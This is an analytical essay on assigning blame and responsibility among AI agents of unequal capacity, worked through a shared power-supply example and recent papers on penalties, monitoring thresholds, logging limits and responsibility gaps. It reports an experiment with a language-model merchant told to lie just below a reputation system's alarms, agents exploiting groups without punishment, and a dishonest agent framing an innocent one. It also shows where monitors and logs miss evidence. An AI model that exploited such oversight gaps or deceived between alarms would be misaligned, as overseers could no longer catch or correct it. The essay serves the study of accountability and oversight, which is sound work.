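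Other experiments give less reason to expect a uniform response. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed to a common pot and could then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it slightly lowered them among the language-model agents, partly because most of the models didn't aim their punishment at low contributors. A central overseer that applies a fixed rule would avoid that mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against letting agents police each other than against penalties in general.

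Agents may also avoid sanctions by leaving. *PAVE* (2026) summarises an experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained to reason at length joined the group without it and exploited that group. On the power site every agent depends on the same supply line, but in an open market an agent's owner could move it to a platform with weaker rules.

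A model may also misread the penalty. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes repeated prisoner's dilemma games in which agents were meant to keep their penalties low. Models that collected lower penalties in English often collected higher ones in Vietnamese, and vice versa. In one Vietnamese version with small numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to misjudge the scale and tried to maximise its penalties. Newer models may do better, but a deduction from the pump's reward can't be misread in this way.

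The timing of penalties matters for language models too. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested a simulated merchant, run by a language model and instructed to lie as much as the reputation system would tolerate. When the system charged for every complaint above a small allowance, consumer harm scored between 0.24 and 0.35. When it imposed a penalty only after a CUSUM alarm, harm scored between 0.52 and 0.71, because the merchant could profit from lies between alarms. Alqithami's framework also waits for a CUSUM alarm before imposing penalties, so it may also let agents profit from misconduct between alarms.

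### What hard constraints can and can't do

A hard constraint such as the supply-line limiter works on all three agents because it doesn't depend on how they respond. In Alqithami's simulations with 100 agents, the hard constraint also produced higher social welfare than the full framework (1.300 versus 1.173) and a more equal division of the resource.

These games suit hard constraints unusually well because the norm concerns a single number that the system can check before it acts. In the market experiment, by contrast, no single quantity amounts to collusion, and a firm with low costs may specialise for legitimate reasons. The evidence is a pattern over several rounds, so an overseer can sanction collusion afterwards but can't easily block it in advance. Suspending a firm is a hard constraint, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used it as a last resort, 12 times compared with 427 fines.

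A hard constraint also doesn't teach a learner to comply. If the limiter always cuts the pump's request for 5 units to 4, requesting 5 brings the same reward as requesting 4, and the pump's table will end up with about equal values for both. When the limiter fails, the pump has no learned preference for requesting 4. A penalty would teach that preference, so a small one for excessive requests may be useful even while the limiter works.

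Penalties also allow exceptions that a limiter can't detect, such as when stock is about to spoil. A fifth unit that would save stock worth 100 is worth the 1.25 charge, but the cold store's program can't make that choice, so its owner has to decide in advance when to pay. Charging owners instead of machines would let the site set the same price for everyone. The pump's owner could include the charge in the pump's reward, the cold store's maintainer could edit the cap, and the delivery company could change the van charger's instructions. However, the machines would change only as quickly as their owners acted, and an owner that rents a sealed service may have no setting to change.

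Neither tool prevents the shortage in which each agent asks for 4 units, because all three comply with the norm. Limiting each agent to a third of the supply would prevent it, but would waste power when needs differ. With requests for 3, 2 and 6 units, the van charger would get only 3.33 units, and 1.67 units would go unused. A price that rises with total demand would ration the supply without a fixed limit, but someone would first have to rewrite the cold store's program to take the price into account.

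## Should agents with less computing power or information meet the same standard?

When the pump takes a fifth unit of power during a shortage, it may have had no way to detect the shortage. The van charger can read the controller's announcements and forecast demand from the delivery schedule, so lack of information would not excuse it for doing the same. Either way, another agent on the site loses a unit of power.

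One view is that agents with less computing power or information should meet the same standard as other agents, because the loss is the same whoever causes it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) defend a legal version of this view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many laws make liability depend on intent, but today's AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so the users of an AI program might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards instead, such as a duty of reasonable care, or strict liability, under which the responsible party pays however careful it was. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2024), they explain that holding AI programs to these standards means holding the people and organisations that implement the programs to them.

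A common standard is also easier to apply because the overseer doesn't have to estimate what each agent could have done. Owners gain nothing by making their agents look weaker than they are.

The other position adjusts blame to what the agent could have known or computed with the resources it had. Researchers often blame an agent for an outcome that it had a strategy to prevent. Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argues that when agents have imperfect information, the agent must also have known that it had such a strategy and what the strategy was. The pump could have prevented the shortage by requesting 4 units but didn't know this, so on Naumov's account it isn't to blame. (A person facing a combination lock fails only the last condition, because they know that some sequence opens it but not which one.) This protects an agent from blame for what it couldn't observe, but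 it also gives the agent's owner a reason to disconnect its sensors.

People's judgements don't clearly favour either position. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, draws on a model by Malle and colleagues in which blame for unintended harm depends on the obligation and the capacity to prevent it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the roles of a human user and an AI system in a story about hacking. When the agents had a medium degree of agency, participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. People may therefore care about both capacity and role, but neither the model nor the experiment shows that they would excuse a machine for having less computing power or information.

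### Blame that falls as the cost of avoiding harm rises

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat blame as a matter of degree. Suppose an agent took action $a$ and could have taken $a'$, and let $\varphi$ be the harmful outcome. They first measure how much more likely $a$ made the harm:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr([\![[A=a]\varphi]\!]_{\mathcal{K}}) - \Pr([\![[A=a']\varphi]\!]_{\mathcal{K}})\big).$$

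Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of situations the agent considers possible, and each term is the probability, judged before acting, that the action leads to the harm. They then reduce the result according to the extra cost of the alternative:

$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi}\,\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),0)}{N}.$$

The cost of an action is $c$, and $N$ is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's blame for the outcome is the highest value of this formula over all its alternatives.

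Suppose the van charger and the pump could each have cut the chance of a shortage by 0.5, and $N$ is 10. The van charger would have had to delay one van, at an extra cost of 2, so its blame is $0.5 \times (10 - 2)/10 = 0.4$. The pump would have had to risk an empty tank, at an extra cost of 8, so its blame is $0.5 \times (10 - 8)/10 = 0.1$. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count time and cognitive effort as costs, so a slow processor can lower an agent's blame in the same way.

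The size of this effect depends on $N$. If $N$ is 100 instead of 10, the two figures become 0.49 and 0.46. As $N$ grows, cost matters less and both figures approach 0.5, as a defender of equal standards would want. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the choice of $N$ as somewhat subjective and expect it to vary with the situation. Their formula can therefore express both positions, but whoever sets $N$ still has to choose between them.

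Differences in information affect the probabilities. Suppose the other agents are requesting 6 units. Without a demand signal, the pump might put the chance of a shortage at 0.3 if it takes 5 units and 0.2 if it takes 4, a difference of 0.1. With the signal, it would know that taking 5 units would cause a shortage and taking 4 wouldn't, so the difference would be 1.

Sometimes an agent should be judged by the beliefs it should have had, rather than those it actually had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about heart conditions, and whose patient dies. They would judge the doctor by the beliefs he should have had. Likewise, if the pump had a receiver that its owner had switched off to save battery, the overseer could use the difference of 1. This also works for the van charger, because the overseer can't tell from its draws what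 its model believed. But somebody must still decide what each kind of device ought to know, so the judgement again depends on capacity.

The definition fits the cold store's program badly, because its code permits only one request at a given temperature. There is no alternative to compare it with, so the program's blame is always zero, though the maintainer who wrote the code did have a choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this case by assuming that agents always have choices.

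### Groups that could have coordinated

The individual definition also fails when many agents cause harm together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. As a group they could have saved the fish, but each correctly expects at least 10 others to overfish, so his own choice makes almost no difference and his blame is close to zero.

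Friedenberg and Halpern therefore compare what the group's members could have brought about by coordinating. In place of two actions, they compare two probability distributions over situations, one without the coordination and one with it. The group's blame relative to that alternative is

$$\delta_G\,\frac{N-\max(\Delta_G,0)}{N},$$

where $\delta_G$ is how much more likely the harm is without the coordination, and $\Delta_G$ is the extra cost of the alternative to group $G$, including the effort of coordinating. The group's blame, $B(G)$, is again the highest value over the alternatives it could have reached. Friedenberg and Halpern divide the blame of all $n$ agents among them with the Shapley value, which gives agent $j$ the share

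$$b_j = \sum_{G \ni j} \frac{(|G|-1)!\,(n-|G|)!}{n!}\,\big[B(G)-B(G\setminus\{j\})\big].$$

The sum covers every group that includes agent $j$, and the term in square brackets is how much $j$'s membership raises that group's blame.

Suppose each agent on the power site asks for 4 units and can give up only one, at a cost of 1. Demand is 12, so no agent can prevent the shortage alone, but any two can. If arranging this by message costs another 1 and $N$ is 10, each pair has blame of $(10-3)/10 = 0.7$, as does the whole group. Each agent's share is about 0.23. Now suppose the pump has no radio and can't join any arrangement. Its share falls to zero, but the group's blame is still 0.7, so excusing the pump raises the other two agents' shares by half, to 0.35 each.

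Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a committee of seven in which five members vote no and a bill fails. They calculate one member's blame as about 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000, and about 0.120 if it would have cost her 500. The whole group's blame is about 0.390 in both cases. Each calculation uses that member's own beliefs and costs, and shares calculated from different members' viewpoints needn't add up to the group's total. An overseer who wants them to add up has to judge every agent from one set of beliefs and costs, though the costs in that set can differ between agents.

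### What could vary with capacity

An overseer could adjust the rule, the evidence it requires, or the consequence of a violation. A looser rule for the pump, such as a limit of 5 units, would shift the burden of its weakness onto the other agents. Adjusting the evidence required seems less harmful, but it can have the same effect.

Suppose the van charger reports every draw, while the pump saves battery by reporting one draw in five, chosen at random. The log then contains all of the van charger's excess draws but only about 20% of the pump's. If the site applies the same rule to both and acts after three recorded violations, it acts against the van charger after three actual violations and against the pump after 15 on average.

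The pump could instead store five draws and send them together. A whole number from 0 to 5 fits in three bits, so all five draws fit in two bytes. The pump would still send one message every five steps, and the overseer would wait up to four steps longer but lose no evidence.

Equal limits on reporting can also create gaps. Weak devices can run Alqithami's small logging program, but his monitor forwards only two records per step, prioritizing the more important ones. The rest remain only in the agent's own buffer, which holds 256 events. At one action per step, the pump's buffer covers 256 steps. If a language-model agent makes six tool calls per step, four of its six records never reach the shared log, and its buffer covers only about 42 steps.

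Using the same alarm threshold for every agent can also produce unequal error rates, even with perfect meters, because some agents behave less regularly than others. Suppose the site checks each agent's daily power use for signs of drift. Daily use follows a bell curve, and both the cold store and the pump average 100 units when they behave normally. The standard deviation is 4 units for the cold store but 8 for the pump, because it experiments. The table shows how often each alarm would go off by mistake and how often it would catch a real rise in average use to 112 units.

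| Alarm | False alarms | Real rise caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cold store, above 110 in a day | 0.6% | 69% |
| Pump, above 110 in a day | 10.6% | 60% |
| Pump, above 120 in a day | 0.6% | 16% |
| Pump, above 110 on average over four days | 0.6% | 69% |

With a common threshold of 110, the overseer falsely suspects the pump about 17 times as often as the cold store, and still misses more of its real drift. Raising the pump's threshold to 120 equalises the false alarm rates, but the overseer then misses most of the pump's drift. Averaging the pump's results over four days halves their standard deviation if the days are independent, which equalises the rates of both false alarms and missed drift but delays the pump's alarm.

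Alqithami recognises part of this problem, noting that larger penalties increase the risk of "over-penalizing honest but noisy agents". He warns that if agents differ in observability or computing power, attribution may correlate with protected attributes such as race or sex and lead to unfair outcomes. He advises auditors to check the distribution of responsibility scores for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule burdens one group more than another.

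His simulations don't measure how large this effect is. They switch the whole population between full and partial observability, so they never compare a well-informed agent with a poorly informed one in the same run. In the resource-sharing game without Byzantine agents, the full framework made the division of the resource slightly less equal in larger groups. With 50 agents, the Gini index was 0.156 under the full framework and 0.141 under plain PPO. The reported figures don't show which agents received smaller shares.

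It seems natural to consider an agent's capacity when deciding consequences, and blame is more useful for choosing the remedy than for setting the penalty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by Cushman showing that people distinguish between how wrong an action is and whether to punish the agent. Scaling penalties to blame can defeat their purpose. Suppose the site charges the full 1.25 for a fifth unit when an agent's blame is 0.4, and a quarter of that, about 0.31, when its blame is 0.1. The fifth unit is worth 1 to the pump regardless of blame, so at the lower charge the pump will keep taking it. The remedy might instead be a receiver for the pump and new instructions for the van charger.

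### Measuring difference and autonomy

If standards are to vary, the overseer needs some way to decide which agents get which standard, and owners' descriptions of their own agents are an obvious thing to distrust. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, offer a measure of how differently agents behave. They collect observations from all the agents while the system runs, give each observation to two policies and compare the resulting probabilities of actions:

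$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} W_2\big(P_i(o_m),\, P_j(o_m)\big).$$

Here $o_1$ to $o_M$ are the observations collected from all the agents, and $P_i(o_m)$ is the distribution of actions that agent $i$'s policy gives for observation $o_m$. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The system's diversity is the average of $d_{ij}$ over all pairs of agents.

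Bettini and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that each had to reach a goal. When all four robots had the same goal, they learned nearly the same policy and their diversity approached zero. With two goals, increasing the number of robots from two to eight reduced diversity from 1.49 to 0.81, because more robots duplicated one another.

A site with 20 pumps could use these distances to decide which pumps can share an alarm threshold. The distances are less suitable for deciding which agents deserve leniency, because they don't distinguish a difference in noise from a difference in average. Two bell curves with the same average and standard deviations of 4 and 8 are 4 apart, and so are two equally noisy ones with averages of 100 and 104. The distance is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which agent is weaker. Two highly capable agents may also be far apart because they do different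 jobs.

Bettini and colleagues also assume that all agents have the same possible observations and actions, and the overseer needs to see the probabilities that the agents' policies produce. The pump and the van charger share neither observations nor actions. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes the requirement for shared observations and actions by learning common representations, and measures differences in observations, objectives and policies separately. Measuring observations separately could help an overseer distinguish an agent that sees less from one with a different objective. It still wouldn't show how much either agent could reasonably have known.

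Autonomy is another possible basis for grading. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score language-model systems by reading their code, without running them, and suggest that such scores could help organisations allocate accountability. They give each system a low, middle or high level on five attributes:

- the actions it can take
- the environment it can reach
- how freely its agents interact
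- how often it consults a person
- how well a user can observe it

A system that can run arbitrary code gets the highest level for actions, and one that never consults its user gets the highest level for human involvement.

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for language-model agents. Eight reached the highest level for actions, and seven never consulted a user. Agreement between the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions. Actions are hard to score because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. Such low agreement makes the scores a weak basis for assigning duties, because what an agent can do is central to how much harm it can cause.

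The scale also measures an agent's power to act unsupervised, which is different from its ability. The cold store's program never consults anyone, so it would score high on that attribute despite being the simplest agent on the site. Cihon and colleagues' approach therefore suits a system in which duties grow with that power instead of with ability. The overseer might demand closer logging of an agent that can run arbitrary code, however simple the agent is. Applying the approach to the van charger would require the vendor to share its code or let somebody else inspect it.

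### Whether leniency rewards weak agents

Holding weaker agents to a lower standard gives owners a reason to deploy them. If the pump's blame is 0.1 and a better-informed controller's would have been 0.4, the pump's owner saves money by going without the better controller and faces less blame afterwards. A firm has the same incentive to replace a trained employee with a cheap program.

One reply is to apply the definition to the owner as well. Suppose the owner could have fitted a receiver at a cost of 1, which would have let the pump fill its tank in time and cut the chance of a shortage by the same 0.5. The owner's blame is then $0.5 \times 9/10 = 0.45$, while the pump's remains 0.1. This fits Baum and colleagues' view that owners must answer for precautions they could have taken earlier.

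The reply works only if somebody examines the owner's choice. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes an earlier experiment in which participants read about AI failures. When a failure involved a moral violation, they judged the AI's part in it to be more wrong, but not that of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. A finding that "the pump was at fault" could end the inquiry too soon. The same paper cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator receives too much of the responsibility. On the power site, that might be a technician on duty who had no say in which controller the owner bought.

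Owners also differ in what they can afford. If the receiver costs a small owner the equivalent of 8, the formula also reduces that owner's blame to 0.1, and the other agents again bear the loss. Ayres and Balkin's approach would prevent this by holding owners to an objective standard, but it could drive some of them off the site.

The site could instead give agents that can't observe demand a tighter limit, such as never taking more than 4 units, whether or not there is a shortage. The pump could then comply without knowing anything about the other agents, and the limit would protect them as well as the original norm did. If shortages occur in 20% of steps, the pump would have to give up a fifth unit that it could have taken harmlessly in up to 80% of steps. Its owner could regain that unit by buying a receiver and moving the pump to the ordinary norm, so a weak controller would no longer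 be an advantage. The site would have to be more careful about applying the same limit to the cold store, because it could spoil the stock on a hot afternoon without a shortage.

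## Can responsibility for a joint outcome always be divided among the agents?

Excusing the pump for what it couldn't have known doesn't reduce the shortage. In Friedenberg and Halpern's calculation, the other two agents took over the pump's share of the responsibility. That works only if those two have no excuse of their own, and when agents keep reacting to one another, all of them may have one.

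In *The Accountability Horizon*, Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga argue that a fair division can be impossible when people and machines influence each other. Their theorem states that once the machines in such a group are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions that Tibebu and Shemtaga consider minimal. If they are right, nobody would be responsible for part of some harms, even with a perfect log and a complete register of owners.

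### Four measures of autonomy and four conditions

Tibebu and Shemtaga describe each group with a structural causal model, a set of equations for the agents' actions and the outcome. The equations also determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Every agent has an equation, whatever its design. Each machine gets four scores, three of which compare it with its human supervisor.

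| Autonomy | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | 1 minus the fraction of the uncertainty about the machine's beliefs that knowing the supervisor's beliefs would remove |
| Executive | The probability that the machine takes an action the supervisor would not approve |
| Evaluative | The distance between the machine's and the supervisor's ratings of outcomes, as a fraction of the largest possible distance |
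| Social | Messages the machine starts by itself, divided by those plus the messages a human directs, plus 1 |

The theorem uses only the product of epistemic and executive autonomy, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call compound autonomy. In their hospital example, a diagnostic model with epistemic autonomy of 0.85 and executive autonomy of 0.30 has compound autonomy of 0.255.

They then set four conditions, or axioms, for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

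1. Attributability: an agent bears responsibility only if its action affects the probability of the outcome.
2. Foreseeability bound: an agent's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches a set minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose $n$ agents form a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one machine, and that only they affect a certain outcome. By attributability, nobody outside the loop bears any responsibility for it. Let $\hat\Lambda$ be the lowest compound autonomy among the machines. According to the lemma at the centre of the proof, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above $1-\hat\Lambda$, because everyone's forecast depends on machines whose actions they can't fully predict. The foreseeability bound then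 limits each share to $1-\hat\Lambda$ and the total to $n(1-\hat\Lambda)$. Completeness requires a total of 1, so a division is possible only if

$$n(1-\hat\Lambda) \ge 1, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \hat\Lambda \le 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

In a hypothetical case, an operator on the power site sets the price of power in response to the pump, the van charger reacts to the price, the cold store reacts to the van charger, and the pump reacts to the cold store. Learning systems run all three machines, each with compound autonomy of 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.75 for four members. Each member can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, so the shares add up to only 0.8 and a fifth is left over.

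The theorem assumes that each machine, with some probability, acts as its supervisor would and otherwise follows its own policy, which depends on private information. Tibebu and Shemtaga also assume that the loop settles into a single equilibrium, and that an agent can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it has some effect on it. The theorem applies only when a loop includes both people and machines. In one of their examples, officials review text drafted by AI systems that don't react to the reviews, so responsibility can be divided at any level of autonomy.

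The theorem is of little use for overseeing very different agents. If the cold store keeps its old program, it does only what its maintainer coded, so its executive autonomy with the maintainer as supervisor is 0. The theorem uses the lowest autonomy among the machines in such loops, so $\hat\Lambda$ is also 0, however unpredictable the van charger is. The leftover can also disappear without anyone understanding the system better, because adding a fifth member that foresees the outcome as poorly as the other four raises the possible total to $5 \times 0.2 = 1$.

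### A flaw in the proof

The step from the limit on each share to the threshold is correct, but the lemma that supplies the limit is not. Its proof goes from the claim that each member has little information about the outcome to the conclusion that each member must give the outcome a low probability. This doesn't follow, since someone with no weather forecast can still be 99% sure that tomorrow will be dry in the Sahara.

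The lemma contradicts itself when there are only two types of outcome, such as a shortage and no shortage. If only the members of the loop affect whether there is a shortage, then only they affect whether there isn't one, so the lemma applies to both outcomes. At an autonomy of 0.8, each member would have to assign each outcome a probability of at most 0.2, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Splitting the outcomes into five or more types removes the contradiction, but any outcome looks unlikely if it is described narrowly enough.

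Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the threshold on 3,000 randomly generated groups of five people and five machines. There was a leftover in every group above the threshold and in none below it, apart from groups with no mixed loop, to which the theorem doesn't apply. This was certain in advance because they computed the leftover as $1-n(1-\hat\Lambda)$, which is positive exactly when autonomy exceeds the threshold. They say that the tests check the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real systems.

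They also claim that transparency and audits can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But a tool that helps the operator predict a machine's beliefs lowers the machine's epistemic autonomy by definition. If such tools reduced compound autonomy from 0.8 to 0.7 in all three machines, the total responsibility that could be assigned would rise from 0.8 to 1.2. So in their model, better interpretability could make it possible again to divide responsibility completely.

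If each agent's share of responsibility has a limit and the limits add up to less than 1, the shares can't add up to 1. Whether this matters depends on the reasons for requiring the shares to add up to 1 (completeness) and for limiting each share.

### Must the shares add up to one?

Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness partly by citing joint and several liability, a legal rule that makes each defendant fully liable for a harm that can't be divided. Suppose a shortage ruins a neighbour's equipment worth 900, and a court holds the site's three owners jointly and severally liable. The neighbour can collect the whole 900 from the delivery company, which can then usually claim contributions from the other two owners. If the pump's owner is bankrupt, the other owners bear the loss instead of the neighbour.

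Each owner is liable to the neighbour for 100% of the harm, so their liabilities add up to 300%, although the neighbour receives only 900 in total. The rule is therefore a good argument for compensating victims in full, but not for requiring shares that add up to 100%. The owners need such shares only to settle accounts among themselves.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, an auditing system for groups of language models and robots, also do without this requirement. They measure how directly an outcome depended on each agent's messages. If preventing the outcome means changing a smallest set of messages $X$ while holding another set $W$ as it was, each message in $X$ gets the degree

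$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X|+|W|},$$

and each agent gets the highest degree of any of its messages. When the three agents on the power site ask for 4 units each, removing any one request lowers demand from 12 to 8 and prevents the shortage. Each agent therefore has a degree of 1, and the total is 3. If the alternative were a request for 3 units instead of no request, two agents would have to change together, so each degree would be 1/2 and the total 1.5.

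Audita then checks separately whether each agent breached a duty. In this shortage all three agents contributed, but none is culpable because none took more than the norm allows. Du and Chen keep the two findings apart because a dishonest agent can make an innocent one look like a cause. The dishonest agent could adopt the rule "if the pump sends its usual request, issue a harmful command", and the harm would then depend on the pump's request. They prove that a compliant agent can't be found culpable in this way, provided that the system can be rerun exactly, agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals the keys used to sign those messages. The power site does not meet the second condition, because its agents also affect one another through the supply line.

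Other methods make the shares add up to 1 by construction. Alqithami's normalised score divides each agent's influence by the total for all agents, so it cannot also limit an agent's share by what that agent could have foreseen. Four agents with equal influence get 0.25 each, even if none of them could have foreseen the outcome with a probability above 0.2. The score also gives no share to the weather, so if a storm halves the supply and ordinary requests cause a shortage, the agents divide all the responsibility among themselves. If the storm cuts the line and no agent's action leads to the shortage, every score is 0 by convention, which contradicts the accompanying lemma that the scores always add up to 1.

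*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) has a similar problem with chains of delegation. It bases an agent's responsibility weight on how much of the decision the agent received and how much it passed on. If each delegating party passes on 80%, the first delegate's weight is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and the weight of the second, who makes the final decision, is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The paper's lemma states that the weights add up to 1, but these add up to 0.8. The formula leaves out the 0.2 kept by the original delegator, who is often the person or firm that the overseer most needs to question.

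### Should poor foresight limit an agent's share?

The foreseeability bound is harder to defend than completeness. Suppose the delivery company, acting alone, charges its vans in a way that has a 1% risk of fire, and a fire breaks out. The bound limits its share to 1%, so at least 99% of the responsibility is unassigned, even though there was only one party and no autonomous machine. This example also undermines Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the members' probabilities sum to at least 1, which is false for any sufficiently unlikely accident.

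They base the bound partly on the principle that "ought implies can". But the delivery company could have charged its vans safely, however unlikely the fire was. They also cite proposals to make liability proportional to the probability that a defendant caused the harm. That probability reflects doubt about what happened, whereas the bound depends on how likely the harm seemed beforehand. In this case, there is no doubt that the company caused the fire.

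Foreseeability makes more sense as a pass-or-fail test. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. Their test is whether a reasonably informed party in the same role should have anticipated this kind of harm, so that nobody benefits from keeping poor records or skipping safety checks. A 1% risk of fire would clearly count as foreseeable. Each party's responsibility is then proportional to how much it raised the probability of the harm.

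Hu and colleagues keep completeness by assigning the remaining responsibility to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, but their definition doesn't determine how much remains. If two parties raised the probability of harm by 0.4 and 0.2, shares of 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.1 for institutions meet all their conditions, but so do shares of 0.2 and 0.1 with 0.7 for institutions. Institutions bear the remainder only if they had the authority and capacity to close the gap and failed to do so. If no such institution exists, part of the responsibility again belongs to nobody.

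### Arranging control so that somebody could have prevented the harm

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) define an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point before the harm occurred, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. They don't divide responsibility into shares. If no agent ever had such a strategy, there is a responsibility gap. A decision process has $k$-oversight if, for every harm that can occur in it, at least $k$ agents are responsible.

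In one example, three factories choose in turn where to dump waste. F1 can use lake A or B, F2 can use B or C, and F3 can use A or C. The fish die in any lake that receives two loads. If F1 chooses A and F2 chooses B, F3 can save the fish by choosing C, so it is responsible if it chooses A. But if F1 chooses A and F2 chooses C, fish die whatever F3 does. F1 and F2 could not be sure of preventing this because the outcome depended on later choices, and by F3's turn it was too late. Four of the six harmful sequences have this kind of responsibility gap, where no single factory is responsible. Putting F2 and F3 under one company closes the gap, because that company can always send the three loads to different lakes after F1 chooses.

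A larger version has six factories. F4 to F6 have the same choices of lake as F1 to F3, and it now takes four loads to kill the fish. If one agent controls all six factories, it can always prevent the harm, which gives one-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov get two-oversight by giving F1 to F3 to one agent and F4 to F6 to another. Either agent can put one load in each lake, and the other can add at most two to any lake, so no lake gets more than three. If fish die, each agent had a sure way to save them and didn't use it. Three agents with two factories each also achieve two-oversight, but the third agent isn't necessary.

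Mohsen and Naumov prove that, in general, if some distribution of control achieves $k$-oversight, $k$ agents are enough to achieve it. If harm is possible, fewer than $k$ are not enough, because $k$-oversight requires $k$ different agents to be responsible. They also give an algorithm that determines whether such a distribution exists and, if so, constructs it.

The algorithm gives each decision point a safety margin, roughly the number of avoidable wrong choices between that point and certain harm. No choice lowers the margin by more than one, and at least one choice always preserves it. One agent then controls every point with a margin of 1, another controls every point with a margin of 2, and so on up to $k$. Any route to harm passes through all these margins, so if harm occurs, each agent must have made a wrong choice.

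The same method works for the shortage on the power site. Suppose the pump, the cold store and the van charger make their requests in that order, and each can ask for 3 or 4 units. Two requests for 4 push total demand above 10. If the pump and the cold store both ask for 4, there is a responsibility gap, because neither could have prevented the shortage alone and the van charger chooses too late to prevent it. Dividing the decisions between two controllers, A and B, closes the gap.

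| Decision | Margin | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pump's request | 2 | A |
| Cold store's request, after the pump asks for 3 | 2 | A |
| Cold store's request, after the pump asks for 4 | 1 | B |
| Van charger's request, after one request for 4 | 1 | B |

Controller A can prevent a shortage by always asking for 3. Controller B can prevent one by asking for 3 whenever somebody has already asked for 4. Each can do this without the other's help, so both are responsible for any shortage. The van charger's remaining decisions can't change the outcome, because by then a shortage is either certain or impossible.

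The arrangement suits different kinds of agents. B's rule fits in one line of code, so a microcontroller could apply it while a language model acts as A. If both controllers ran the same model, they might fail together, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found with copies of one model. The arrangement also takes decisions away from the owners, and control of the cold store depends on what the pump has just requested. It assumes that the controllers see every earlier request and that the harmful outcomes are known in advance.

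The number of possible sequences is another obstacle. Mohsen and Naumov's algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the decision graph. But if the graph is a tree, the number of endings doubles with every two-way choice, from 64 for six factories to about a billion for thirty. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) shows that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient general procedure can check whether a mechanism is free of gaps.

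Stricter requirements for responsibility leave less room for agents to share control. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) studies yes-or-no decisions in which everyone sees all earlier moves. It proves that only an "elected dictatorship" guarantees a responsible agent whichever answer results, meaning that the agents' moves always lead to a point where one agent can decide either way. This result doesn't apply to peer oversight, which requires responsible agents only for harm. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) treats shared responsibility for an outcome as a defect, and proves that avoiding it also requires an elected dictatorship. An overseer who wants exactly one responsible agent for every outcome therefore has to give up the safety of having two agents who can each stop the same harm.

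### Whether a gap needs filling

Andreas Matthias began the philosophical debate in 2004 by arguing that nobody can be responsible for a learning machine's behaviour if nobody can predict it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide this worry into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two others, one for gaps in knowledge and one for misaligned control.

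Distinguishing a lack of knowledge from a lack of control is useful because the two problems call for different remedies. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes systems in which one agent directs others. The directing agent has nominal authority but sees little of the others' reasoning, while the other agents control the actions without knowing the wider context. A better log could help the directing agent understand what the others are doing, but it wouldn't give that agent the power to stop them.

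Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a serious problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga associate him with the view that existing institutions can deal with any responsibility left unassigned. A legislature can make the delivery company pay for harm its agent causes without finding anyone at fault, much as Ayres and Balkin propose. An insurance fund could pay if no single owner can. Compensation seems sufficient for the neighbour with the ruined equipment, but it doesn't establish who acted wrongly, and it prevents the next shortage only if those who pay can change how the agents behave.

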